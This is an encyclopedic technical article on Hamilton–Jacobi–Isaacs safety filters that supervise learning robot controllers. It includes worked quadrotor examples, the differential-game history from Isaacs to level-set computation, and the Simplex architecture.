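# Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs safety filters for learning controllers

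## How a safety filter supervises a learning controller

A Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs safety filter is a program that supervises a learning controller and takes over shortly before failure becomes unavoidable. A learning controller is a control policy, in training or already in use, that has no safety guarantee. Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and shifts the policy towards those that earn more reward. Early in training, the policy's actions may be close to random. This trial and error does little harm in a simulator, but on a real drone or car a single bad trial can destroy the machine or injure someone.

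The filter does not change the learning algorithm. Many times a second, it checks the state of the machine or the action that the controller proposes, and it usually passes the action on unchanged. When safety requires it, the filter substitutes a safe action, which is called an override. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides any safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a scheme for intervening. In the filters treated here, a single function supplies both the monitor and the fallback. The filters are named after the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) inequality, a partial differential equation with an obstacle condition, which this function solves.

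### Why avoiding failure now is not enough

An engineer first defines the failure set, the states that the machine must never enter. A state is all the numbers that the model needs to predict the machine's motion, so it includes velocities as well as positions.

A supervisor must act before failure becomes unavoidable, so it can't block only the actions that lead straight into the failure set. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which no steering will keep it there. A robot can likewise be unable to avoid an obstacle that is still some distance away, because of its speed, its heading or the obstacle's motion (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot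 Navigation*). Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as those from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state.

The filter therefore works with the safe set, which is smaller than the region outside the failure set. The safe set is the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system out of the failure set for every disturbance the designer has allowed for. Its shape depends on the dynamics. For a model car on a race track, Wang and colleagues computed the safe set at several speeds and found that it shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

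### The safety value function and the switching rule

The system has state x, control u and disturbance d. The control is the command sent to the motors, and the disturbance is everything else that moves the system, including wind, friction and errors in the model. The state follows ẋ = f(x, u, d), where u and d stay within stated bounds. A margin function l(x) encodes the failure set by being negative inside it and zero or positive everywhere else. Engineers usually use the distance to the set's boundary, with a minus sign inside the set.

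The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from x onwards when control and disturbance both play optimally, the control to keep the margin large and the disturbance to make it small:

$$V(x)=\inf_{\beta}\;\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l\big(x(t)\big)$$

The innermost term takes the worst moment of one trajectory, so a single brief violation makes the value negative. The symbol β denotes the disturbance's strategy, which can depend on the control applied so far but not on later commands. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* why the method assumes the most harmful disturbance within the bound. A control that keeps the system safe under that disturbance also keeps it safe under every milder one. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

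V also yields the action to use in an override. Its gradient ∇V points in the direction in which safety increases fastest, and the safe policy is the control that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V:

$$\pi^*(x)=\arg\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\;\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

The switching rule of Fisac and colleagues needs only V and π*. If V(x) > 0, the filter applies whatever action the learner chooses. Otherwise, it applies π*(x).

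The filter can let the learner apply any control while V is positive and intervene only when V reaches zero, because the state moves continuously and must pass through the boundary of the safe set to leave it. The safe set is closed, so a state on the boundary, where V(x) = 0, is still safe, and some control there will keep it safe. Nagumo's theorem of 1942 gives the exact condition for a smooth V whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary: trajectories stay in the safe set if and only if, at every boundary point, the state's velocity points inward or along the boundary, so that V is not decreasing.

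At the boundary, the filter could apply any control that keeps V from falling, including the one closest to the learner's choice. Fisac and colleagues prefer the control with the largest predicted gain in safety, because a larger gain helps if the model is somewhat wrong.

### A quadrotor above a floor

One example is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, flying above a floor. Its state is its altitude h and downward speed v, and the margin is l = h. Full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 6 m/s². The disturbance, such as a downdraught, can reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s².

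While the craft descends, its best control is full thrust and the worst disturbance is a steady push down, so the craft can count on slowing at a = 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 m/s². Braking from speed v at that rate covers a distance of v²/(2a). The lowest altitude still to come is therefore

V = h − v²/(2a).

If the craft is hovering or climbing, the lowest altitude is the present one and V = h.

At a descent speed of 3 m/s, the braking distance is 9/9 = 1.0 m. The filter lets the learner command anything above that height and applies full thrust at 1.0 m. With no disturbance to allow for, the braking distance would be 9/12 = 0.75 m.

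The rate of change of V shows what the filter is doing at that moment. If u is the net upward acceleration that the motors command and d the downward push, then during a descent

dV/dt = v · ((u − d)/a − 1).

This rate grows with u for any d, so the safe policy is always full thrust. With u = 6 and d = 1.5, the rate is zero, so V stays at zero while the craft slows, and after two thirds of a second the craft comes to rest at floor level without crossing the limit. In still air, the same thrust initially raises V at 1 m/s, so the state moves off the boundary and the learner gets control back almost at once. If the learner immediately dives again, the filter overrides it again, a rapid alternation that engineers call chattering.

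A larger assumed disturbance leaves the learner less space. The table shows the height at which the filter must act. It also shows the area of the safe set for descending flight (height against speed, under any fixed ceiling) as a share of its area with no disturbance.

| Assumed disturbance (m/s²) | Braking to count on (m/s²) | Height of override at 3 m/s (m) | Safe descending states |
|---|---|---|---|
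| 0 | 6.0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 87% |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 71% |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 50% |

The quadrotors of Fisac and colleagues flew in a room with 2.8 m between floor and ceiling. If a designer assumed a downdraught of 4.5 m/s², the filter would not let this craft descend at 3 m/s from any height in that room, so a learner could gather no experience of such descents. Underestimating the downdraught is worse. A filter built for still air would not intervene in a 3 m/s descent until the craft was 0.75 m above the floor. If a downdraught of 1.5 m/s² then arrived, the craft would hit the floor at 1.5 m/s even with its motors at full thrust.

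### Checking actions instead of states

The rule based on V(x) presupposes a filter that watches the state without a break. Digital controllers work in steps and hold each command until the next one, and Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time, as Wabersich and colleagues note. The usual remedy is to judge the proposed action as well as the present state. The safety critic Q(x,u) is the safety value of taking action u now and following the safe policy afterwards:

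$$Q(x,u)=\min\big\{\,l(x),\ \min_{d} V(x^{+})\,\big\}$$

where x⁺ is the state one step later. The filter passes the learner's action if Q(x,u) ≥ 0 and overrides it otherwise. V(x) is the value of Q for the best available action.

Suppose the quadrotor is at 1.5 m, descending at 3 m/s, and each command lasts a tenth of a second. V is 0.5. If the learner commands just enough thrust to balance the quadrotor's weight, V is 0.09 one step later in the worst case, and the filter allows the command. If the learner switches the motors off, the quadrotor may be falling at 4.1 m/s from 1.14 m by the next check, where V = −0.75 and a crash is unavoidable. The filter blocks that command, but a rule that checked only the current V would allow it.

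A filter of this kind is least-restrictive if it overrides the learner only when the learner's action could take the system out of the safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call such a filter perfect, meaning that its output always keeps the next state in the safe set and that it does not change any action that already does so. Recent work applies the same test to systems other than drones. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes it for a robot hand turning an object, with a learned Q-function. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the worst-case next value for systems whose physics is hard to write down.

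### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies only to systems that start inside the safe set, and it depends on five assumptions. Some of these are easy to violate, as the quadrotor shows.

- The model f is correct. A payload of a tenth of the craft's weight would cut its net acceleration at full thrust from 6 to about 4.6 m/s², which uses up nearly the whole allowance for wind. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, treat changes of mass in flight as a reason to recompute V.
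- The disturbance stays within its bound. The proof needs this only where V = 0, as Fisac and colleagues showed, because an unexpected push in the interior still leaves the filter its chance at the boundary.
- The filter knows the true state. An altimeter that reads 0.1 m too high delays the override to 0.9 m, and in the worst downdraught the craft lands at nearly 1 m/s. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, add that the error keeps changing as new measurements come in, so a fixed extra margin can be too small at one moment and wasteful at another.
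- V is exact. Computers approximate it, on a grid or with a neural network, and the dangerous error is a false negative, an unsafe state that the approximation calls safe. Wabersich and colleagues override at V ≤ ε instead of V ≤ 0, with ε = 0.02 in their pendulum example, to absorb numerical error.
- Switching is instantaneous. If the learner has the motors off at the boundary and the filter responds 0.02 seconds late, the craft is already about 0.2 m short of stopping distance. Perfectly instant switching has a problem of its own, since the rule could then call for infinitely many switches in a finite time. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by keeping the safe policy on for a short interval once it starts.

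### Penalties and limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning has simpler ways to discourage failure, most commonly subtracting a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. For example, if a shortcut earns 10 extra points but has a 5% chance of collision, the expected penalty is 5 points, so a reward-maximising policy takes it. A penalty of −1,000 would rule out that shortcut but not one with a 0.5% chance of collision. With any finite penalty, the policy will still risk a collision if the chance is small enough relative to the extra reward.

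Another method, called a constrained Markov decision process, leaves failures out of the reward and caps their expected total. If each crash counts as 1 and the cap is 0.01 per flight, a policy that crashes once in a hundred flights satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that crashes every time from one starting point and never from any other, if only one flight in a hundred starts there. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that the constraint is an aggregate over starting states and trajectories, so individual trajectories can break the limit even when training has found the optimum.

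Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety requirements by strength. At the strongest level, a constraint holds at every step. At the next, it holds with a stated probability, and at the weakest, the method only encourages it. They put both penalties and expected-cost limits at the weakest level. Oh and colleagues require the strongest level. For every trajectory that starts in the safe set, the probability of ever entering the failure set must be zero.

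The weaker methods are still useful because they need neither the value function V nor a bound on the disturbance d, and because some limits are matters of degree. For example, a battery reserve can be a requirement on the mission as a whole, whereas a collision must be ruled out at every moment. The filter's stronger guarantee depends on the bound on d. If engineers estimate that bound from flight data and it holds only with high probability, the guarantee also becomes probabilistic and drops to the middle rank.

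## From pursuit games to computed safe sets, 1951–2005

The theory behind the safety value function grew out of a military problem. In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mostly for the US Air Force. RAND's staff wanted to find the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft, but they rejected one proposal after another because the aircraft could do something to defeat it. The University of St Andrews' *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes Isaacs's recollection of realising that the problem couldn't be solved without also finding the aircraft's best evasion. He called such problems differential games. In these games, two players with opposed aims steer one system whose motion follows a differential equation.

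In the game that became the standard example, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more sharply. Isaacs described the game in a 1951 report, *Games of Pursuit*, which a mathematical journal rejected. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published *Differential Games* in 1965. The book's preface, reprinted in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, already mentions collisions between aircraft. Isaacs treated these as a game in which both pilots try to miss each other, so both players maximise. Safety filters later used the hostile version of the game, with the disturbance as the pursuer.

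### The barrier

In some games the players care about an amount, such as the time until capture. In others, which Isaacs called games of kind, they care only whether capture happens at all. If some starting positions lead to capture and others to escape, a surface called the barrier separates them. Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2014), in *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, describe it as semipermeable, because the state can cross it only if one of the players makes a mistake. Let ν be the direction perpendicular to the barrier, pointing to the escape side, with the evader choosing u and the pursuer choosing d. Then at every point of a smooth barrier

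$$\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\;\nu\cdot f(x,u,d)=0 .$$

When both players play optimally, the state moves along the surface. The barrier is the boundary of the safe set, and ν is the direction of ∇V there.

Exarchos and colleagues solved a reversed form of Isaacs's car-park game, in which an agile pedestrian tries to touch a car that has a minimum turning radius. Their formula shows that a pedestrian moving at half the car's speed can force contact only within 120° of the car's direction of travel, since the car pulls away from a pedestrian further back. Steering does not affect this condition, because turning the wheel at the moment of contact cannot change whether the gap is closing. The driver therefore has to turn earlier. The barrier marks the last positions from which turning can still avoid contact, and it runs outwards from the two 120° points on the contact circle.

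### The order of play

The formula for the barrier puts the maximum before the minimum, and the order can change which states are safe. Suppose a system has one state, ẋ = (u − d)² − ½, where the control u and the disturbance d lie between −1 and 1 and failure means x < 0. If the disturbance can see u before it chooses, it sets d = u, x falls at ½ per second, and no state is safe. If the disturbance has to choose first, the control can always make (u − d)² at least 1, so x rises and every state with x ≥ 0 is safe.

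For any dynamics, the max-min is never larger than the min-max. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) therefore made the conservative choice of letting the control play first and the disturbance respond.

When a game is played over an interval of time, "replying" needs a more careful definition. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) compared several in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. If both players fix their whole signals in advance, the control cannot react to anything, as a feedback controller does. If the disturbance can depend on the control's entire future signal, it is too strong. Letting both players react to the current state would be the natural choice, but it is hard to turn into a differential equation.

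Mitchell and colleagues chose nonanticipative strategies, the strategies β in the definition of V. Such a strategy assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal, and if two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbance signals assigned to them must also agree up to time s. Because the disturbance can depend on the control at the same instant, it has slightly more information than state feedback would give it. The exact unsafe set may therefore be too large but never too small.

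This can be needlessly pessimistic when d stands for an unknown constant. If an engineer treats a quadrotor's uncertain payload mass as a disturbance, the worst case includes a mass that jumps from moment to moment.

In many systems the order makes no difference. Isaacs's condition is that

$$\max_{u}\min_{d}\;p\cdot f(x,u,d)=\min_{d}\max_{u}\;p\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

for every state x and every vector p. It holds whenever f is a sum of one term containing u and another containing d, because each player then optimises a separate term. The quadrotor satisfies it, since thrust and downdraught simply add. For such separable systems, as the CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, points out, the optimal control needs only state feedback.

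### Deriving the HJI inequality

Tomlin and colleagues illustrate the idea without calculus, using a game with finitely many states. They start with every state outside the failure set, then delete each state in which, for every control action, the disturbance has a response that leads to failure or to a state already deleted. They repeat this until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the safe set.

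In continuous time, a short interval δ takes the place of one move. Let V(x, τ) be the smallest margin that will occur within the next τ seconds under best play, so that V(x, 0) = l(x). The smallest margin over τ seconds is either the smallest over the first δ seconds or the smallest over the rest:

$$V(x,\tau)=\inf_{\beta}\sup_{u(\cdot)}\min\Big\{\min_{0\le s\le \delta} l\big(x(s)\big),\;V\big(x(\delta),\tau-\delta\big)\Big\}$$

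This is dynamic programming, which splits a long decision into a first step and an optimal remainder. The HJI inequality follows when δ shrinks to zero.

1. The present moment counts towards the minimum, so V(x, τ) ≤ l(x).
2. Suppose V(x, τ) is strictly below l(x). The worst moment then lies in the future, and for small δ only the second entry in the braces matters. To first order that entry equals V(x, τ) + δ(∇V·f − ∂V/∂τ). Cancelling V(x, τ) from both sides and dividing by δ gives ∂V/∂τ = H(x, ∇V), where H(x, p) = max over u of min over d of p·f(x, u, d). H is called the Hamiltonian.
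3. Suppose instead that V(x, τ) = l(x). The worst moment may be now, so the second entry can be larger than V. All that follows is ∂V/∂τ ≤ H(x, ∇V).

One line covers all three steps:

$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V,\;\;H(x,\nabla V)-\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=l(x)$$

At every point, both entries are nonnegative and at least one is zero. Mathematicians call l an obstacle because V can equal it but never exceed it. The states where V(x, τ) < 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force failure within τ seconds.

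As τ grows, V(x, τ) can only fall. If it settles, the time derivative vanishes and the limit V(x) satisfies

$$\min\big\{\,l(x)-V(x),\;H(x,\nabla V)\,\big\}=0 .$$

This last equation has solutions other than V. Any constant below the lowest value of l satisfies it, since the gradient of a constant is zero. V is the largest solution, and a program computes it by starting from l and increasing τ.

Researchers needed several attempts to put the "worst moment so far" into the equation. A simpler game that scores only the final state would count the quadrotor as safe even if it dived through the floor, as long as it came back up before the end. Tomlin and colleagues corrected for this only where V was already zero or negative, which could make V jump and therefore hard to compute accurately. Mitchell and Tomlin, in *Level Set Methods for Computation in Hybrid Systems*, instead took the minimum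 in a separate step. That version worked numerically but later proved wrong for some nonconvex problems.

In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment, so that it can hold the state in the failure set once the state enters. They proved that this modified game has the same unsafe set as the original and that its value satisfies ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, ∇V)}. Wherever V is smooth, this agrees with the obstacle form, because V never increases with τ. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) extended the approach to tasks in which the system must reach a target as well as stay out of the failure set.

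### Checking the quadrotor

The quadrotor's value function was V = h − v²/(2a) in a descent and V = h otherwise, with a = 4.5 m/s². In a descent, H is the max-min of the rate of change found earlier, v·((u − d)/a − 1), which is zero at full thrust against the strongest downdraught. The inequality requires H = 0 there because V is below l = h. When the craft hovers or climbs, V equals l = h, which changes at the rate −v. H is then −v, which is zero or positive, as the inequality requires.

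H = 0 also means that V stays constant while both sides play optimally. The following numbers are for a start at 1.5 m and 3 m/s, with full thrust against the strongest downdraught.

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Descent speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | V (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

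The finite-horizon value also has a simple formula. For τ shorter than the braking time v/a, the lowest height comes at the end of the interval, so V(x, τ) = h − vτ + aτ²/2. For longer τ, V stays constant. For a descent at 3 m/s, a horizon of two thirds of a second is enough to give the infinite-horizon value.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation used the gradient of V, but V does not always have one. A robot rolling straight at a round pillar can swerve left or right, and each choice has its own smallest future margin. V is the larger of the two. The margins are equal on the centre line and a different one is larger on each side, so V drops to a sharp crease there and has no gradient. Mitchell and colleagues note that such creases can appear even when l and f are smooth.

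Requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists admits false solutions. Consider a canal 2 m wide and let W(x) be the distance to the nearer bank. W is zero at both banks and satisfies |W′| = 1 everywhere except at the middle, where its slope jumps from +1 to −1. A zigzag with two small peaks can also be zero at the banks and have slope ±1 everywhere except at its corners, but it is not the distance to the nearer bank.

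Michael Crandall, Pierre-Louis Lions and Lawrence Evans found the right selection rule in the early 1980s. Tomlin and colleagues explain it by adding a small smoothing term, ε times the second derivative, solving the smoothed equation, and letting ε shrink to zero. In the canal, the smoothed equation is |W′| − εW″ = 1. At the bottom of a rounded valley, W′ is zero and W″ is zero or positive, so the left side cannot equal 1. At the top of a rounded peak, W′ is also zero, but W″ = −1/ε satisfies the equation. This rules out the zigzag, which has a valley between its two peaks, and leaves the true distance as the only limit. The limit is called the viscosity solution because the smoothing term acts like the viscosity of a fluid.

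A second definition avoids the limit and tests V with smooth functions that touch it at a point.

- If a smooth function φ touches V from above at x, then V(x) ≤ l(x) and H(x, ∇φ) ≥ 0.
- If φ touches V from below at x, then V(x) = l(x) or H(x, ∇φ) ≤ 0.

Where V is smooth, φ has the same gradient as V, and the two tests together reduce to the HJI inequality. Where V has a kink, they allow only kinks that the game can produce. The pillar produces a valley because the control picks the better of two options, and the canal produces a ridge because an adversary would push towards the nearer bank.

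For the time-dependent problem, Mitchell and colleagues' proof uses a 1984 theorem of Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis, which identifies the value of a differential game with the viscosity solution of its Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. That solution is continuous and gives numerical methods a well-defined function to approximate, even where V has no gradient.

### The class of least restrictive controllers

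Isaacs wanted each player's optimal strategy, but an engineer who only has to keep a system safe can accept many strategies. In *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999) ranked safety above efficiency. The designer first computes the whole class of controllers that keep the system safe, then optimises efficiency within that class. Unlike a penalty for failure, this ranking never allows extra risk in exchange for better performance.

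The year after, Tomlin and colleagues wrote the class as a set of permitted controls at each state of the safe set:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\text{every } u & \text{if } x \text{ is inside the safe set}\\[2pt] \{\,u:\ \min_d \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\ge 0\,\} & \text{if } x \text{ is on its boundary}\end{cases}$$

A control scheme is "least restrictive" if no safe scheme could permit more controls. Within such a scheme, a designer might pursue secondary goals such as passenger comfort, fuel efficiency and lower emissions. Later work replaced these goals with a learning controller. For hybrid systems, the least restrictive scheme also permits every control outside the safe set, where no control can guarantee safety. The filter of Fisac and colleagues applies the safe policy there, which is more sensible in practice because the real disturbance may be milder than the worst case.

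Heymann, Lin and Meyer, in *Synthesis of Minimally Restrictive Legal Controllers for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, reached a similar idea from computer science. In discrete-event systems, such as production lines, a supervisor can only forbid events, and a good one forbids an event only when it would let the system break the specification. They extended this idea to systems with continuous motion, using a controller that intervenes only when a violation would otherwise become inevitable.

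They also pointed out that this is useful in practice because engineers can run the controller alongside any other, whatever its purpose, without verifying the combination again. The same property lets a safety filter supervise a policy that changes with every training step. Their algorithm covers only systems whose rates of change lie between constant limits, and it may never terminate.

In viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin began in the 1970s to study systems that must stay within constraints, the safe set is called the discriminating kernel. It extends the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints forever, to systems with an adversary. Mitchell and colleagues compare viability methods with the Hamilton–Jacobi approach. Viability methods can handle some discontinuous dynamics, and by 2005 they had numerical schemes whose errors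 were guaranteed to fall on a chosen side of the set's true edge. But because they compute only a set, they locate its edge no more finely than the grid spacing, and they do not show how far a safe state is from danger or which control would move it further away.

### Aircraft and platoons that switch modes

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with jumps between modes, as when an autopilot switches from holding speed to holding altitude. The disturbance may be able to force a jump, and the control may be able to escape by making one. Tomlin and colleagues alternate two computations. The first finds the jumps that can take the system out of the current candidate set and the jumps the control can use to stay in it. The second solves a pair of coupled HJ equations to find the states from which the disturbance can drive the system to failure, or to a jump out of the set, before the control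 can reach a jump that keeps the system inside. They then remove those states from the set and repeat both computations.

In the first example, two aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart. When they come close, each turns 90° to the right, flies a half circle and resumes its course. The computation ended after three rounds. It gave the earliest relative position at which the turn is safe, the latest by which it must begin, and the smallest turning radius that works. From some starting positions, the manoeuvre cannot prevent a loss of separation, whenever it begins.

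The second example keeps an airliner within limits on speed and climb angle, using figures for a DC-8 at cruising speed. The permitted region is a rectangle, and the safe set is that rectangle without two corners. In one corner the aircraft is slow and climbing steeply, and even full thrust will not keep its speed above the minimum. In the other it is fast and descending steeply.

In this example, the least restrictive class lets the autopilot do anything inside the safe set. Along the minimum-speed edge, it may use any thrust that at least balances drag and the pull of gravity along the flight path. On the curve that cuts off the slow corner, it must use full thrust and keep the nose as low as the limits allow.

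The algorithm also wrongly classified the entire rectangle as safe when applied to the full set of flight modes, because in the model the autopilot could stay in an unsafe corner by switching modes infinitely often in zero time. Tomlin and colleagues corrected the error by requiring a minimum time in each mode.

The two aircraft examples, as they worked them out, contain no disturbance. The adversary appears in the third example, where one group of closely spaced automated cars follows another. In the worst case, a bump from behind speeds up the leader of the rear group by 3 m/s, a similar bump slows the last car of the front group by 3 m/s, and the front group then brakes at 6 m/s² while the rear group brakes at only 5 m/s². If both groups start at 30 m/s, the rear group needs 33²/10 = 109 m to stop and the front group needs 27²/12 = 61 m. The gap must therefore be at least 48 m, close to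 the 50 m that highway designers had proposed.

Braking as hard as possible is the best response in this game, as intuition suggests. Tomlin and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true if the rules allow gentle collisions between the groups.

### Computing V for two aircraft

For most systems, nobody can solve the HJI inequality by hand. The level-set method, which Stanley Osher and James Sethian published in 1988, represents a moving surface as the places where a function on a grid equals zero. The surface can then split, merge or form corners without special treatment. For safety, the surface is the edge of the unsafe region and the function is V. A program updates V at every grid point, one small step of τ at a time.

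An upwind scheme estimates the gradient by taking differences on the side from which information arrives, so it doesn't average across kinks. Tomlin and colleagues used a simple scheme of this kind for their first aircraft example. With about 90,000 grid points, each round took 1,400 time steps and about 75 minutes on a 300 MHz workstation.

Mitchell and colleagues tested a more accurate version on a game between two aircraft at the same altitude, which later papers call Air3D. One aircraft evades and the other pursues. Both fly at constant speed and choose only how fast to turn. Only their relative position matters, so three numbers suffice: the pursuer's position (x, y) as seen from the evader, with x pointing forwards, and the difference in heading ψ. With speeds v_e and v_p and turn rates u and d,

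$$\dot x=-v_e+v_p\cos\psi+u\,y,\qquad \dot y=v_p\sin\psi-u\,x,\qquad \dot\psi=d-u .$$

The margin is the distance between the aircraft minus the required separation r. For turn rates of at most A for the evader and B for the pursuer, and p = ∇V, the Hamiltonian is

$$H=-p_1v_e+p_1v_p\cos\psi+p_2v_p\sin\psi+A\,|p_1y-p_2x-p_3|-B\,|p_3| .$$

The two turn rates appear in separate terms, so Isaacs's condition holds. Each pilot does best by turning as hard as possible one way or the other, except where the relevant term is zero.

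This game makes a good test because differential game theory gives the exact answer when the two aircraft are identical. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed surface with about 240,000 exact points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. This accuracy is possible because V is continuous, so a program can interpolate between grid points to find where V crosses zero. Older methods computed the shortest time to capture, which often jumps at the edge of the unsafe set and is constant outside it. A filter operates in those outside states, where V has a usable gradient.

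The scheme is designed to minimize error but does not control its sign, so the computed safe set can include a thin layer of unsafe states (false negatives) near its edge.

Mitchell and colleagues also report a trial on about 1,600 cases from the Oakland centre, which directs high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada. The program computed unsafe sets in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates. It then checked each pair of aircraft twice, once with each aircraft as the pursuer. It found every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one real conflict, between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and another from Anchorage to Los Angeles, the human controller had sent the Philadelphia flight down to 24,000 feet. The trial used recorded flights and tested only detection, not control of the aircraft.

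### The cost of a grid

The two-aircraft game has three state variables, and the computing time and memory the method needs grow quickly with that number. A grid with 81 points per axis has 81ⁿ points in n dimensions. The table is based on eight bytes per value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 52 kB |
| 3 | 531,441 | 4.3 MB |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 344 MB |
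| 5 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 28 GB |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 TB |

A computer that takes one minute to update every point of the three-dimensional grid would take about a year to update the six-dimensional one, and a full solution takes hundreds of such updates. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six. Mitchell and colleagues found that computations in one to three dimensions were fast enough for interactive work, while those in four or five were slow but feasible. The usual model of a quadrotor that can tilt and turn has twelve state variables, which would need 8 × 10²² points. Twelve years later, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, still listed high-dimensional state spaces among the difficulties of verifying such systems.

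Decomposition, which replaces one large problem with several small ones, helps in some cases. Suppose a drone moves along three axes, with a separate control and disturbance for each, and must stay inside a rectangular room. It is safe exactly when it is safe along every axis. Three grids of 6,561 points can then replace one grid of 2.8 × 10¹¹ points, and V is the smallest of the values computed for the three axes.

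A square pillar in the middle of the room breaks this equivalence. The drone hits the pillar only if its positions along both horizontal axes are within the pillar's range at the same moment, and neither small problem includes that timing. The designer can still call a state safe if the drone can avoid the pillar's range along one axis for ever. This test is sound, but it rejects many states from which the drone could have flown round the pillar. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same trade-off for projections of a large unsafe set onto smaller spaces, where any error enlarges the unsafe set. In 2005 they were still working out which systems the result would be useful for. Neural networks later made it possible to approximate V without a grid.

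## The first filters around robots that learn, 2010–2019

By 2010, engineers could compute a safe set for a system with a few state variables, and reinforcement learning had produced good robot controllers. Few people, however, ran the learning on the robot itself. Gillula and Tomlin (2012) explained in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* that misleading training data could cause the robot to take a catastrophic action.

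Researchers who trained robots on hardware relied on improvised precautions. Fisac and colleagues list a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over remotely, a car that practised slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor inside a safety net. These precautions do not generalise well, and handing control to a pilot is a notorious cause of accidents. Training in a simulator first shortens the dangerous period but does not eliminate it, because the real machine always differs somewhat from the simulated one.

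Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describes a 1967 test flight of the X-15 in which the aircraft's adaptive control system began to oscillate. The pilot could not pull out of a dive and died when the aircraft broke up.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

Software engineers had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to replace the control software of a running plant without trusting the new version. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a system that allows this and demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

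The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that normally runs the plant but has no proof of correctness, a simple baseline controller that has such a proof, and a switching program that monitors the plant. The program hands control to the baseline just before the plant leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline can still keep it safe. This requires checking only that the resulting state is recoverable, not that the advanced controller's commands are correct. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

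A safety filter has the same structure, with the learning controller in the advanced role and the safe policy as the baseline. In Simplex, the engineer usually picks the baseline first, and the recoverable region is limited to the states that controller can handle, whereas the HJI computation finds the best fallback and the largest region together. The quadrotor in the earlier example can count on slowing at 4.5 m/s² and needs 1.0 m to stop from 3 m/s. If its baseline controller never used more than 80% of full thrust, it could count on only about 1.3 m/s² and would need 3.4 m.

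Reachability later improved Simplex. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* reports a verified region more than twice as large as that of the earlier design method, so the advanced controller could stay in control more often. Engineers still use Simplex around neural networks. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted it to neural controllers, noting that the traditional version treats the advanced controller as a black box. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to a rover and to a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm.

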